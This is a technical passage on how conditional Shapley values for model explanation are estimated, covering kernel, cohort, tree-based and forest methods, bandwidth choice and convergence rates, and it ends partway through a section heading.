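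Three neighbours are enough for this purpose because the random errors average out over the many starting rows. Counting the starting row as a neighbour does no harm either, since its output is a fair draw from the distribution at its own feature values. Neither argument works for a single prediction, because the random error in an average of three outputs doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, and including the explained point pulls the estimate towards $f(x^\ast)$. An estimate at one point converges only if the neighbours get closer and their number rises without limit as the dataset grows. A nearest-neighbour estimator meets both conditions if the number of neighbours grows more slowly than the number of rows, for example as the square root of the number of rows.

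Broto and colleagues proved that their estimates of Shapley effects converge if the model's output is bounded and the features have a joint density that is bounded and continuous almost everywhere. The theorem also allows categorical features if the program breaks ties between equally close rows at random. They tested the method on a linear model with ten normal features, which the theorem doesn't cover because the output is unbounded. With 10,000 rows, the squared errors added up to 0.0066 for hybrid points and 0.0074 for observed rows, compared with 0.0059 for an estimator that used the exact conditional distributions.

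*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) also describes the method as less accurate than sampling from known distributions, but notes that it avoids errors from assuming the wrong distribution. The method can be slow because it needs a new search for each coalition. In *SHAFF* (2021), Bénard, Biau and colleagues tried the original software on ten features, and it did not finish within 24 hours on 16 processor cores.

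### Cohort Shapley

In the cohort Shapley method of Mase and colleagues, the user decides for each feature separately which values count as similar to the explained point's value, so the method needs no overall distance. The cohort for $S$ contains all observed rows that are similar to the explained point on every feature in $S$, and $v(S)$ is the mean output over these rows.

The rule for a feature can require equal values, a difference of at most $\delta$, or a difference of at most a set percentage of the explained point's value. This suits mixed data, because the rule can require equality for a categorical feature and allow a tolerance for a continuous one. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) requires equality on every feature, which is exact matching. Amoukou and colleagues propose dividing each continuous feature into ten bins with equal numbers of rows and matching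 on the bins. Matching rows then become scarce about as quickly as in the earlier example with ten values per feature.

Besides avoiding impossible hybrid points, cohort Shapley gives two columns with identical values equal credit, provided that they have the same similarity rule. If the model uses only one of the columns, perhaps because of a random choice during training, the marginal version gives that column all the credit.

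The Boston housing data contain a less extreme case. Mase and colleagues counted districts as similar on a feature if they differed by less than a tenth of the distance between its 5th and 95th percentiles. The model hardly used the proportion of land zoned for large lots, and baseline Shapley values gave this feature no credit, but cohort Shapley gave it a large share. Districts with many large lots rarely have a high proportion of low-status residents, which the model did use, so restricting the cohort on one feature also restricted it on the other. Because cohort Shapley can credit features the model doesn't use, it is suitable for checking whether a lender's algorithm disadvantages a group through other features, even if group membership is not an input. Mase and colleagues caution that a large share is a reason to investigate and does not prove discrimination.

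The price is that the attributions depend on the tolerances. Suppose two identical columns are evenly spread between 0 and 100, the model returns their common value, and the explained point has 100 in both. Let the tolerance be 40 for the first column and 10 for the second. The cohort means are 50 with nothing known, 80 with the first column known, and 95 with the second or both known. The shares are then

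$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(80 - 50) + \tfrac12(95 - 95) = 15, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(95 - 50) + \tfrac12(95 - 80) = 30$$

The second column gets twice the credit for the same information. If the first column's tolerance were 100, every row would count as similar and that column's share would be zero. Experts on the subject may be able to choose sensible tolerances, but they can't calculate from the data whether 10 years of age is comparable to $5,000 of income. As with a fixed bandwidth, adding rows does not remove the structural error.

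### TreeSHAP

A decision tree can learn the tolerances. It sorts rows by a series of tests, such as whether age is above 25, until each row reaches a leaf, which holds a number that is the tree's prediction. Rows on the same side of a split count as similar on that feature, so the condition "age equals 20" becomes "age is at most 25". Taking the logarithm of a feature doesn't change which rows count as similar, because it keeps the values in the same order.

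*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which takes its splits from the model it explains. The original version, path-dependent TreeSHAP, estimates $v(S)$ by starting at the top of the tree. If a split uses a known feature, the algorithm follows the branch that the explained point takes. If it uses an unknown feature, the algorithm follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training rows. The estimate is the weighted average of the leaf values it reaches. Processing all coalitions at once makes this fast. Explaining a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds.

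The weights are wrong when features are dependent. In an example adapted from Lundberg and colleagues, a decision tree predicts a risk of 100 for patients with both fever and cough, and 0 for everyone else. Of 100 patients, 45 have both symptoms, 45 have neither, 5 have only a fever and 5 have only a cough. The tree splits on fever first and then, for patients with a fever, on cough. The task is to explain the prediction for a patient with both symptoms.

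If only the cough is known, the correct value is 90, because 45 of the 50 patients with a cough also have a fever. TreeSHAP gives 50 instead. The tree splits on fever first, and TreeSHAP weights each branch by ½ because half of all patients have a fever, even though fever is more common among patients with a cough. If only the fever is known, TreeSHAP gives the correct value of 90, because the split on cough comes later and its weights are calculated only from patients with a fever.

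With a mean prediction of 45, the resulting shares are 47.5 for fever and 7.5 for cough. If the tree had split on cough first, its predictions would be the same but the shares would be swapped. The conditional and marginal versions both give 27.5 to each symptom. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) makes the general point that path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates neither version, and that its results depend on the structure of the trees as well as on their predictions.

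Since the proportions in this example are exact, more data would not change the result. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) traces the error to an implicit assumption that the splitting features are independent of the others. When all the features are independent, TreeSHAP's weights converge to the right values. A later variant, interventional TreeSHAP, averages over hybrid points and estimates marginal Shapley values.

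Amoukou and colleagues keep the model's leaves but calculate better weights. For each leaf the explained point could reach given its known features, they take the rows that satisfy the leaf's conditions on those features and find the fraction that lies in the leaf. They then rescale the fractions to sum to 1. When only the cough is known, the fraction for the no-fever leaf is 0.5, because the leaf has no condition on cough and contains half of all patients. The fraction for the leaf with both symptoms is 0.9, because it contains 90% of patients with a cough. Rescaling these fractions gives an estimate of 64, which is better than 50 but still too low. If the tree also split the patients without a fever by cough, the estimate would be exactly 90.

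This estimator converges if the leaves shrink to points as the data grow, while each still contains enough rows. But the leaves belong to the model being explained, so collecting more rows for the explanation doesn't make them smaller. Many popular models consist of shallow trees with large leaves.

### Trees fitted to the features

Redelmeier and colleagues instead fit new trees only to describe how the features depend on each other. For each coalition, they grow a conditional inference tree that predicts the unknown features from the known ones. At each node, a statistical test checks whether the unknown features depend on any known ones. If the evidence is strong enough, the tree splits on the known feature with the strongest dependence. Otherwise, the node becomes a leaf. The program then finds the explained point's leaf, draws rows from it at random, and averages the model's outputs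 on the hybrid points.

The neighbourhoods are therefore narrow only where the unknown features change. If the features are independent, the tree shouldn't split, and the method correctly averages over every row. This happened in simulations with up to four independent categorical features, where the attributions were identical to marginal ones. Categorical features need no encoding, because a split can divide the categories into two groups.

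In simulations with three or four categorical features, the tree method was more accurate than the kernel method of Aas and colleagues at every correlation tested. With three features of four categories each and a correlation of 0.9, its average error was 0.029, against 0.066 for the kernel method. With two categorical and two continuous features, the kernel method was more accurate at correlations of 0.3 and 0.5 (0.091 against 0.106 at 0.5), the two were almost equal at 0.8, and the trees were more accurate at 0.9. The trees may have done worse at the lower correlations because a leaf has hard edges, and an explained point near an edge has most of its neighbours on one side.

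The estimates converge only if the leaves keep shrinking wherever the distribution of the unknown features varies and the number of rows in each leaf keeps growing. Whether both happen depends on the stopping rule and on whether the test detects every kind of dependence.

### Projected forests

A random forest grows each tree on a random sample of the data. Its prediction is a weighted average of the training outcomes, and each row's weight depends on how often it shares a leaf with the point of interest. The forest therefore works like a smoothing kernel whose shape and width vary across the data. But these weights are based on all the features, while estimating the conditional expectation for a coalition requires comparing rows only on the known features.

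Bénard and colleagues solve this with projected forests, which ignore every split on an unknown feature. At such a split, the program sends the training rows and the explained point down both branches, so each can end up in several leaves. It then averages the outcomes of the training rows that share all of the explained point's leaves. If no row does, it goes back to an earlier level of the tree. In the fever example with only the cough known, the patients who share all the leaves are the 50 with a cough, so the estimate is 90, whichever symptom the tree splits on first.

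The method averages over observed rows and needs only one forest. In two simulations with correlated features, it was nearly as accurate as growing a new forest for every coalition, with total errors of 0.25 against 0.23 in one and 0.15 against 0.13 in the other. Bénard and colleagues average recorded outcomes to estimate Shapley effects. Amoukou and Brunel (2021) point out in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* that averaging a model's outputs instead makes it possible to explain the model's predictions. They use projected forests to estimate the probability that an individual prediction would stay about the same if only some features were known.

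This approach has a weakness because the forest chooses its splits to predict the outcome from all the features together. If body mass index adds nothing once blood pressure is known, a forest that always picked the best split might never use it. The projected estimate for body mass index alone would then be the overall mean, even though the two features are correlated. Ordinary forests partly avoid this because they consider only a random subset of features at each split. To prove convergence, Bénard and colleagues also assume that the forest has a small probability of considering only one randomly chosen feature at a split, so that every feature eventually gets splits.

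The proof also requires the true relationship between features and outcome to be continuous, and the features to have a density on a bounded range that never falls to zero. This rules out data in which some combinations of features are impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 21 years of driving experience. The number of leaves per tree must also grow more slowly than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rows used for each tree. For a million rows, that logarithm is about 20, whereas a fully grown tree has a number of leaves comparable to the number of rows. The theorem shows that projected forests can converge, but it doesn't cover forests as people usually grow them.

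Amoukou and Brunel prove that estimates of the conditional probabilities converge at individual points. *Random forest estimation of conditional distribution functions and conditional quantiles* (2020) proves a similar result for ordinary forests, where all features are known. One of its main conditions is that the distribution of the outcome varies less and less within each leaf as the amount of data grows.

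## How is a bandwidth chosen, and how accurate are the results?

The best bandwidth gives estimates closest to the true conditional expectations, but in practice these are unknown. Users therefore either choose a bandwidth from the data using a statistical criterion or accept a fixed value. Simulations, where the true expectations are known, show how well each option works.

### The corrected Akaike criterion

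Aas and colleagues treat each conditional expectation as a regression problem. For a coalition $S$, row $i$ has the response $y_i = f(x^\ast_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S})$, the model's output on the hybrid point, and the predictors are the row's own values on $S$. The kernel estimate $\hat y_i$ at row $i$ is a weighted average of all the responses, including $y_i$ itself, so a narrow kernel fits the responses closely partly because each response contributes to its own estimate.

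To correct for this, Aas and colleagues use the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), which Hurvich, Simonoff and Tsai (1998), in *Smoothing parameter selection in nonparametric regression using an improved Akaike information criterion*, derived for kernel estimators and other smoothers. It gives each bandwidth a score, and the lowest score wins:

$$\text{AICc} = \log \hat\tau^2 + \frac{1 + \operatorname{tr}(H)/n}{1 - (\operatorname{tr}(H) + 2)/n}, \qquad \hat\tau^2 = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n (y_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

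The first term measures fit, and the second penalizes flexibility. $H$ is the smoother matrix, whose entry $H_{ij}$ is row $j$'s share of the weight in the estimate at row $i$. Its trace, $\operatorname{tr}(H)$, is the sum of each row's share in its own estimate. With a bandwidth near zero, each row's estimate depends only on that row, so the trace is $n$ and the fit is perfect. With a very large bandwidth, every row has a share of $1/n$ in every estimate, so the trace is 1. The trace therefore acts as a count of parameters, ranging from one (a single overall mean) to one per row.

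The "corrected" in AICc's name refers to an adjustment for small samples. According to SAS's software manual *The LOESS Procedure*, older criteria tend to give too little smoothing in small datasets, and slight changes in the data can change the amount considerably. The AICc penalty rises steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of rows.

Take the earlier example, $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that feature 1 is known and there are 2,000 rows. These are approximate average values:

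| Bandwidth | $\operatorname{tr}(H)$ | $\hat\tau^2$ | Penalty | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 110 | 0.335 | 1.118 | 0.02 |
| 0.15 | 18 | 0.356 | 1.019 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.384 | 1.006 | 0.05 |

The narrowest kernel fits best, with a residual variance of 0.335. But this is below the variance of feature 2 given feature 1, which is 0.36, so the kernel overfits, and the penalty more than cancels its advantage in fit. At a bandwidth of 0.5 the penalty is small, but structural error makes the fit worse. The criterion is lowest at a bandwidth between about 0.15 and 0.2.

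Aas and colleagues print the penalty with the denominator $1 - (\operatorname{tr}(H) + 2)/2$, where Hurvich and colleagues divide by $n$ instead of 2. This must be a misprint, because the printed formula would make the penalty negative and give the widest kernel in the table the best score, about −1.4 against −1.1 for each of the others. The software probably used the right formula, because a criterion that favoured very wide kernels would have produced nearly marginal attributions, and the method did better than that in the experiments.

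Even the correct formula adds up squared residuals over all the training rows, so it finds the bandwidth that works best on average across the data, which may not be the best one at the explained point. In the example, moving the explained point changes every response by the same constant, so AICc chooses the same bandwidth for every explained point. But of the three bandwidths compared earlier for this model (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5), 0.5 was best at the centre and 0.2 was best at $x_1 = 3$.

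### Three versions and their costs

The exact version runs a separate bandwidth search for every coalition and every explained point, or about a million searches for ten features and 1,000 explained points. Each trial bandwidth also requires computing the weights between all pairs of training rows, or 4 million for 2,000 rows. Aas and colleagues used this version only with three features.

The approximate version by Aas and colleagues uses one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size, chosen by minimising the sum of those coalitions' AICc scores. With ten features, it needs nine bandwidths per explained point instead of 1,022. Computing time falls by a smaller factor, because the program still scores each trial bandwidth on every coalition of that size. They describe even this version as quite time-consuming.

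The third version sets $\sigma = 0.1$ for every coalition and skips the search, which makes it about as fast as the original KernelSHAP. Aas and colleagues introduced this value as a faster alternative to AICc and did not derive it from theory. A fixed value also doesn't adjust to the size of the dataset, so with a tenth as many rows, the same kernel has a tenth as many effective neighbours.

The fixed value, $\sigma = 0.1$, is nevertheless the package's default. The current manual, *Package 'shapr'* (version 1.0.8) by Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, also lists two AICc options, one with a bandwidth for each coalition size and one with a single bandwidth for all sizes. The AICc search starts at 0.1, uses up to 1,000 samples and stops after at most 20 steps. With any of these options, the program by default averages over at most 1,000 rows per coalition, chosen for their largest weights. The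 kernel method was the default estimator in an older version of *shapr*. Users now have to choose an estimator, so $\sigma = 0.1$ applies only if they choose the kernel method and keep its default settings.

### Tests with three features

Aas and colleagues tested the three versions on simulated data, for which they could calculate the true conditional Shapley values. In each of ten runs, they drew 2,000 new training rows, fitted a model and explained 100 new predictions, for a total of 1,000 explained points. They measured accuracy by the mean absolute error, the average distance between the estimated and true Shapley values over all features and points. Every method could use at most 1,000 rows or random draws per coalition.

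The three features were drawn from a normal distribution with correlations from 0 to 0.98, a skewed distribution with heavy tails, or a mixture of two normal clusters. The model was either a linear regression or a set of 50 boosted trees fitted to an outcome that changes in steps. The kernel methods were compared with the marginal version and two methods that assume a distribution. The normal method fits a multivariate normal distribution to the features and draws the unknown ones from it, given the known ones. The copula method keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes a normal pattern only for the dependence between features.

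With normal features and a linear model, the marginal version was accurate only when the features were nearly independent, and every other method beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The normal method was generally the best, as expected, since its assumption held. Among the kernel methods, AICc beat the fixed bandwidth, probably because it can widen the kernel when the features are only weakly related. If the features are independent, hybrid-point averaging has no structural error, so a narrow kernel discards useful rows without any benefit.

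With skewed, heavy-tailed features and a linear model, $\sigma = 0.1$ was instead more accurate than AICc at every level of skewness. In this distribution, the unknown features vary more when the known ones are extreme. AICc assumes that the responses vary equally around their mean everywhere, and a few extreme rows can dominate its sum of squared residuals. That may explain the result, though the experiment doesn't test it. With the same kind of features but boosted trees, the three kernel versions were almost equally accurate.

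The exact and approximate versions of AICc gave similar results throughout, and the approximate one was sometimes better, so Aas and colleagues recommend it. Choosing a separate bandwidth for each coalition is more flexible, but it also creates more chances to overfit the sample.

Across the six combinations of features and models, the choice between a kernel and an assumed distribution often mattered more than the choice of bandwidth. The kernel methods did best when the features formed two clusters, but the normal method did best with normal features for both models. For the boosted trees with strongly skewed features, the normal and copula methods were also preferable to the kernel methods.

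### Tests with ten features

With ten features, Aas and colleagues dropped the exact version of AICc and added combined methods, which use a kernel for coalitions of up to three features and an assumed distribution for larger ones. When the features were normally distributed, the results resembled those with three features. The method that assumes a normal distribution was generally the best, and the combined methods also did well.

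The hardest test used skewed, heavy-tailed features resembling those of a real mortgage dataset, with boosted trees as the model. The kernel methods in this test all had $\sigma = 0.1$:

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Marginal version | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Normal | 0.377 |
| Kernel | 0.307 |
| Kernel up to three features, copula above | 0.236 |
| Kernel up to three features, normal above | 0.199 |

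The kernel method alone had about 74% less error than the marginal version, and the kernel and normal methods combined had about 83% less. TreeSHAP did no better than the marginal version, which ignores the dependence between features. Part of the large gap between the marginal and kernel errors arises because the marginal version estimates a different quantity, while the test measures error only against the conditional answer.

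The combination performed best because its two parts fail on different coalitions. The kernel assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it has too few nearby rows when many features are known. For 2,000 rows of independent normal features and $\sigma = 0.1$, the effective number of rows at the centre is about 280 with one known feature, 78 with two, 28 with three, 11 with four and 5 with five. Skewed and correlated features would give different numbers but a similar decline.

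The normal method estimates ten means and 55 variances and covariances from all 2,000 rows, rather than from neighbours, and uses these 65 numbers for every coalition. Its weakness is that it assumes a normal distribution. With one known feature, it has to draw the other nine, and drawing them from the wrong kind of distribution can change the model's average output considerably. With eight known features, it draws only two, and the known values usually restrict them to a narrower range. *shapr* similarly suggests simple models when few features are unknown and many are known, and more flexible methods for the reverse.

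In the combined method, the kernel handles only 175 of the 1,022 coalitions. But these carry a third of the weight in the Shapley formula, because they make up three of the nine coalition sizes. They are also the coalitions where the kernel has the most neighbours.

The result is less conclusive about the cut-off of three features. Aas and colleagues set it informally after noticing, while running these experiments, that the kernel was weak with many known features. They suggest choosing the cut-off more systematically by cross-validation, which tests each possible value on held-out data. The best cut-off probably depends on the number of rows and on how far the data are from a normal distribution.

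Aas and colleagues also applied the winning combination to the mortgage data itself, with 28 features and 12,696 training rows. The combined and marginal methods largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest, but differed greatly on two others with strong dependence. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted probability of default the most under the combined method lowered it the most under the marginal method. They trust the combined method more because of its results in the simulations. But nobody knows the true conditional values for these customers, and the two methods estimate different quantities, so the disagreement doesn't measure the error of either method.

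### A test against the marginal answer

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) tested the same kernel estimator on measurements from smartphones that people carried during everyday activities. The data have 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained the prediction for a random row. They calculated the attributions from 1,000 rows, once with the marginal version and once with the kernel.

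They then compared both sets of attributions with $\beta_j(x^\ast_j - E[X_j])$, the exact marginal answer for a linear model, which Janzing and colleagues regard as correct for causal reasons. The kernel method estimates conditional attributions instead, so by this measure even a perfect conditional estimator would have an error of 1.2 on each feature at the point (1, −1) in the first section's example.

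In their other experiments, they simulated normally distributed features and drew the unknown ones from their true conditional distribution, so no kernel smoothing was involved. The conditional attributions still differed from the marginal ones because the two are defined differently. The smartphone test combines this difference with the kernel's own errors and can't separate them. Too much smoothing would even improve the score on this test, because attributions from hybrid points approach the marginal answer as the bandwidth grows.

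There is also some doubt about which bandwidth Janzing and colleagues used. They report setting $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and call this the package's default, but the manual gives the default as $\sigma = 0.1$. If they did set $\sigma^2$ to 0.1, the bandwidth was 0.32. For normally distributed features, two of them known, smoothing would then preserve a fraction 0.83 of the dependence instead of 0.98. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional estimates can differ from marginal attributions in real data, but not how accurate a kernel is.

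### Errors in individual explanations

An average error over 1,000 points can hide large errors at some of them. In Olsen's simulation, described earlier, the errors were largest far from the centre of the training data, and a point with a large error under one method usually had a large error under the others too. Agreement between two estimators is therefore weak evidence that an explanation of an unusual case is right.

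Methods that correctly assumed the features were normally distributed had the smallest errors, both on average and in the outer regions. They can use the whole dataset to estimate how the features are related, which reduces but doesn't eliminate the error where few rows are nearby.

Olsen measured each point's distance from the mean of the training data, but noted that this doesn't work for data with several clusters. The mean of two clusters can lie in the empty space between them, so the points closest to the mean may have the fewest neighbours. For a kernel method, the effective number of rows is a more direct indicator of too few neighbours.

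These results concern absolute errors. The errors can be larger relative to the shares when a prediction is close to the average. Olsen thinks users can be less careful if they only want a rough ranking of the features, but should consider where the explained point lies before using the numbers in further analysis.

### Do accurate conditional expectations give accurate attributions?

The comparisons between AICc and a fixed bandwidth date from 2019, and the package has since gained several other estimators. Newer work often compares different kinds of estimator instead of bandwidths. For example, Aanes (2026), in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer*, tests new regression methods against the package's existing ones. Since performance depends heavily on the data, *shapr* recommends trying several estimators on one's own dataset and comparing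 their scores on a criterion called $\text{MSE}_v$:

$$\text{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{N_{\mathcal S}} \sum_S \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \bigl(f(x^{(i)}) - \hat v(S, x^{(i)})\bigr)^2$$

Here $N_{\mathcal S}$ is the number of coalitions, $N$ is the number of explained points, and $\hat v(S, x^{(i)})$ is the estimate for coalition $S$ at point $x^{(i)}$. The formula compares each estimate with the full prediction, so it doesn't require the true conditional expectation. This works because the conditional expectation is the best guess at the prediction from the known features. The expected score equals the average squared error in $\hat v$ plus the variation in the predictions that the known features can't explain. That variation is the same for every estimator, so a lower expected score means more accurate estimates of $v$.

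A user could compare bandwidths in the same way, but only if the explained points are not training rows. When an explained point is a training row, a bandwidth near zero gives $\hat v(S) = f(x^\ast)$ for every non-empty coalition, so these coalitions add zero to the score. The criterion would then favour the useless equal split that exact matching produces. AICc needs its penalty to prevent the same problem.

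Even with new points, the unexplained variation can hide the difference between two bandwidths. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, perfect estimates would score 0.90 on average over the two single-feature coalitions. With unlimited training data, hybrid-point averaging would score 0.964 at a bandwidth of 0.5, and the marginal version would score 2.5. A hundred explained points are easily enough to rule out the marginal version as an estimate of the conditional one. But the difference of 0.064 between hybrid-point averaging and perfect estimates would have a standard error of about 0.04, even if both were scored on the same hundred points.

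The score also weights coalitions differently from the Shapley formula, which gives each coalition size equal weight. If a program uses all the coalitions of ten features, those with four, five or six known features make up two thirds of the score, and those with one make up 1%. An estimator can therefore score well even if its estimates are poor when only one feature is known, though those estimates affect the attributions much more than they affect the score.

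A more basic problem is that errors in $v$ can cancel or add up in the attributions, depending on their signs, but $\text{MSE}_v$ penalises both cases equally because it squares the errors before averaging them.

A better estimate of one conditional expectation can even make the attributions worse. For the same model at the point (1, 0.5), the correct conditional shares are 2 and 0.5. With unlimited data and a bandwidth of 0.5, hybrid-point averaging makes both $\hat v(1)$ and $\hat v(2)$ too low by 0.16, but these errors cancel and the shares are still correct. If a criterion reduces the bandwidth to 0.1 for the coalition of feature 2 alone, the error in $\hat v(2)$ shrinks to about 0.008 but no longer cancels the error in $\hat v(1)$, and the shares become 1.92 and 0.58.

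The bound given earlier guarantees accurate attributions if the estimates for all coalitions are accurate, and in practice more accurate estimates tend to come with more accurate attributions. According to *shapr*, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* found a roughly linear relationship between $\text{MSE}_v$ and the mean absolute error of the attributions. This supports using $\text{MSE}_v$ to reject clearly inferior estimators. It is weaker evidence for choosing between two similar bandwidths, or for trusting the explanation of a single prediction, because the relationship is between averages over many points.

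## How fast does the error shrink as data grow?

With more data, a kernel estimator can use a smaller bandwidth and still find enough neighbours, so its structural and random errors can both shrink. In *Shapley Curves*, Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle (2022) derive how fast these errors shrink and construct confidence intervals for the attributions at a single point.

They attribute the true regression function, $m(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$, which is the mean outcome $Y$ among cases with features $x$. In the previous sections, the target was a fixed model $f$, and only the distribution of the features was unknown. In the car example, $f(x^\ast)$ is the crash probability that a model predicts for person A, while $m(x^\ast)$ is the real crash rate among drivers with the same features as person A. The value function becomes $v(S) = E[Y \mid X_S = x^\ast_S]$, and the shares add up to $m(x^\ast) - E[Y]$.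 The analyst now also has to estimate the full coalition's value from noisy data, since drivers with identical features can have different outcomes.

### Local linear regression

Miftachov and colleagues estimate each $v(S)$ by local linear regression. The Nadaraya–Watson estimator takes a weighted average of the neighbours' outcomes. Local linear regression uses the same kind of weights to fit a straight line through those outcomes, or a plane if there are several known features:

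$$\min_{a,\,b}\ \sum_i K\!\left(\frac{x^{(i)}_S - x^\ast_S}{h}\right)\bigl(y_i - a - b^\top (x^{(i)}_S - x^\ast_S)\bigr)^2$$

The estimate is the fitted $a$, the height of the line at the explained point.

The slope $b$ corrects for neighbours that lie mostly on one side. For the 18-year-old drivers in the earlier example, whose neighbours are all older, a fitted line extends the trend back to 18. If risk changes linearly with age, the structural error is zero at any bandwidth. The same is true of the two-feature linear model with normal features, where plain averaging lost part of the correlation. Only curvature causes structural error. The drawback is a larger random error at the edges of the data, where a few neighbours on one side give a poor estimate of the slope.

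### One regression per coalition

The component-based estimator fits a separate regression of $Y$ on the known features for each of the $2^d$ coalitions, then puts the estimates into the Shapley formula. Miftachov and colleagues measure its accuracy by the mean integrated squared error (MISE):

$$\text{MISE} = E\int \bigl(\hat\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

This adds up the squared error in feature $j$'s share over all possible inputs and averages the total over the datasets that could have been drawn.

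For one coalition of $s$ features, the rate follows from a short calculation. The structural error is proportional to $h^2$, so its square is proportional to $h^4$. The number of neighbours is proportional to $nh^s$, so the variance of the random error is proportional to $1/(nh^s)$. The two shrink equally fast when $h$ is of order $n^{-1/(4+s)}$, which makes the MISE of order $n^{-4/(4+s)}$. The error in a share is a weighted sum of the errors in all the coalitions, so the slowest coalition sets the pace. This is the full one, with all $d$ features:

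$$\text{MISE}(\hat\phi_j) = O\bigl(n^{-4/(4+d)}\bigr)$$

No estimator can guarantee a faster rate if all we know about $m$ is that it has two continuous derivatives. The table converts the rate into amounts of data. (Cutting the MISE tenfold reduces the typical error by a factor of about 3.2.)

| Features | Extra data to cut the MISE tenfold | Extra data to halve the typical error |
|---|---|---|
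| 1 | 18 times | 6 times |
| 3 | 56 times | 11 times |
| 5 | 180 times | 23 times |
| 10 | 3,200 times | 130 times |
| 20 | 1,000,000 times | 4,100 times |

These rates require the bandwidth to shrink slowly as the data grow, so a fixed bandwidth, such as *shapr*'s default, can't achieve them. With ten times as many rows, the best bandwidth falls by 37% for a coalition of one feature and by 15% for a coalition of ten.

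The proof contains a mistake that doesn't affect the rate. It assumes that the square of a weighted sum of errors is at most the sum of the weighted squares, which is false when several errors push a share in the same direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a valid bound with a larger constant.

Like the convergence proof for projected forests, the theorem also requires a feature density that never falls to zero on the region studied.

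Stronger assumptions about $m$ can stop the rate from depending on $d$. If $m$ is a sum of one-feature functions and the features are independent, each feature's share is its own function minus that function's mean. Miftachov and colleagues note that the MISE is then of order $n^{-4/5}$, so cutting it tenfold takes about 18 times as much data, however many features there are. But when the features are independent, a kernel isn't needed to estimate the dependence between them.

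### Equal errors for every feature

In very large samples, the full coalition's error outweighs all the others. It has a weight of $1/d$ in every feature's share, so

$$\hat\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x) \approx \frac1d\,\bigl(\hat m(x) - m(x)\bigr)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $j$, so the error is the same for every feature. If the regression overestimates person A's crash risk by five percentage points and there are ten features, each feature gets half a percentage point too much, including irrelevant ones. Miftachov and colleagues prove that this error is approximately normally distributed. Its variance is proportional to the noise in the outcomes at $x$ and inversely proportional to the density of the data there.

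However, this approximation is poor for realistic amounts of data, because the smaller coalitions' errors shrink only slightly faster than the full coalition's. With three features, the typical error is of order $n^{-1/3}$ for a two-feature coalition and $n^{-2/7}$ for the full coalition. Multiplying the data by a thousand reduces the ratio of the first error to the second by only 28%. With ten features, the same increase in data reduces the ratio of a nine-feature coalition's error to the full coalition's by only 7%.

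### What changes for a fixed model

The theorems don't cover the usual task of explaining a fixed model $f$, but their proof suggests a rate for it. The full coalition's value is then $f(x^\ast)$, which is known exactly. Among the remaining coalitions, the error shrinks most slowly for those with $d-1$ features, so the MISE should be of order $n^{-4/(3+d)}$. This rate needs the theorems' smoothness conditions, so it wouldn't apply to boosted trees, whose outputs change in steps.

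The error shrinks modestly faster. Cutting the MISE tenfold would take about 32 times as much data with three features, instead of 56 times, and about 1,800 times as much with ten features, instead of 3,200 times.

The errors would also no longer be equal across features. If the estimate for the coalition that lacks only feature $j$ is too high by $e$, the attribution to feature $j$ falls by $e/d$ and the attribution to each other feature rises by $e/(d(d-1))$. The size of $e$ depends partly on how much the model's output varies when only feature $j$ is unknown. If the other features nearly determine feature $j$, or if the model hardly uses it, the random error is small even with only a few neighbours. A fixed model can therefore be much easier to explain accurately than the true regression function, even though the errors shrink at similar rates.

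### Fitting the full model once

The component-based estimator needs 1,024 regressions for ten features. The integration-based estimator needs only one. It fits the full regression $\hat m$ and averages out the unknown features:

$$\tilde v(S) = \int \hat m(x^\ast_S, x_{\bar S})\; p(x_{\bar S} \mid x^\ast_S)\;dx_{\bar S}$$

Analysts do this when they train a model and then compute its conditional Shapley values, so the result also shows how errors in the model carry over to its explanations.

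Miftachov and colleagues prove that this estimator has the same rate and the same large-sample variance as the component-based one, but a different structural error. Its single bandwidth suits the full regression but is too wide for smaller coalitions. With ten features and 10,000 rows, the full regression needs a bandwidth of order $n^{-1/14}$, or about 0.52, while a regression on one feature needs $n^{-1/5}$, or about 0.16. If the constants are equal, the single bandwidth is 3.3 times too wide for the one-feature regression and makes its structural error about 11 times as large. Averaging over the unknown features reduces the random error for small coalitions but doesn't remove the structural error.

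Their formulas imply that either estimator can have the larger structural error, depending on the feature, although they describe the integration-based estimator's as larger. Let $L(x)$ be the sum of the second derivatives of $m$, a measure of its total curvature. The component-based estimator gives every feature a structural error proportional to $L(x)/d$, while the integration-based estimator gives each feature an error proportional to its own Shapley share of $L$. In an additive model with independent features, a feature with a straight-line effect has no share of the curvature, so the integration-based estimator gives it no structural error. The component-based estimator would still give it $1/d$ of the error that the other features' curvature causes.

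The proof assumes that the analyst knows the conditional densities $p(x_{\bar S} \mid x^\ast_S)$, which is the part of the problem that smoothing is supposed to solve. If the features are normal and the analyst assumes so, estimating the densities adds an error of order $n^{-1/2}$, which is negligible compared with the rest of the error. A kernel estimate of the densities adds an error of order $n^{-2/(4+d)}$, which is as large as the regression error.

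### Simulations with three features

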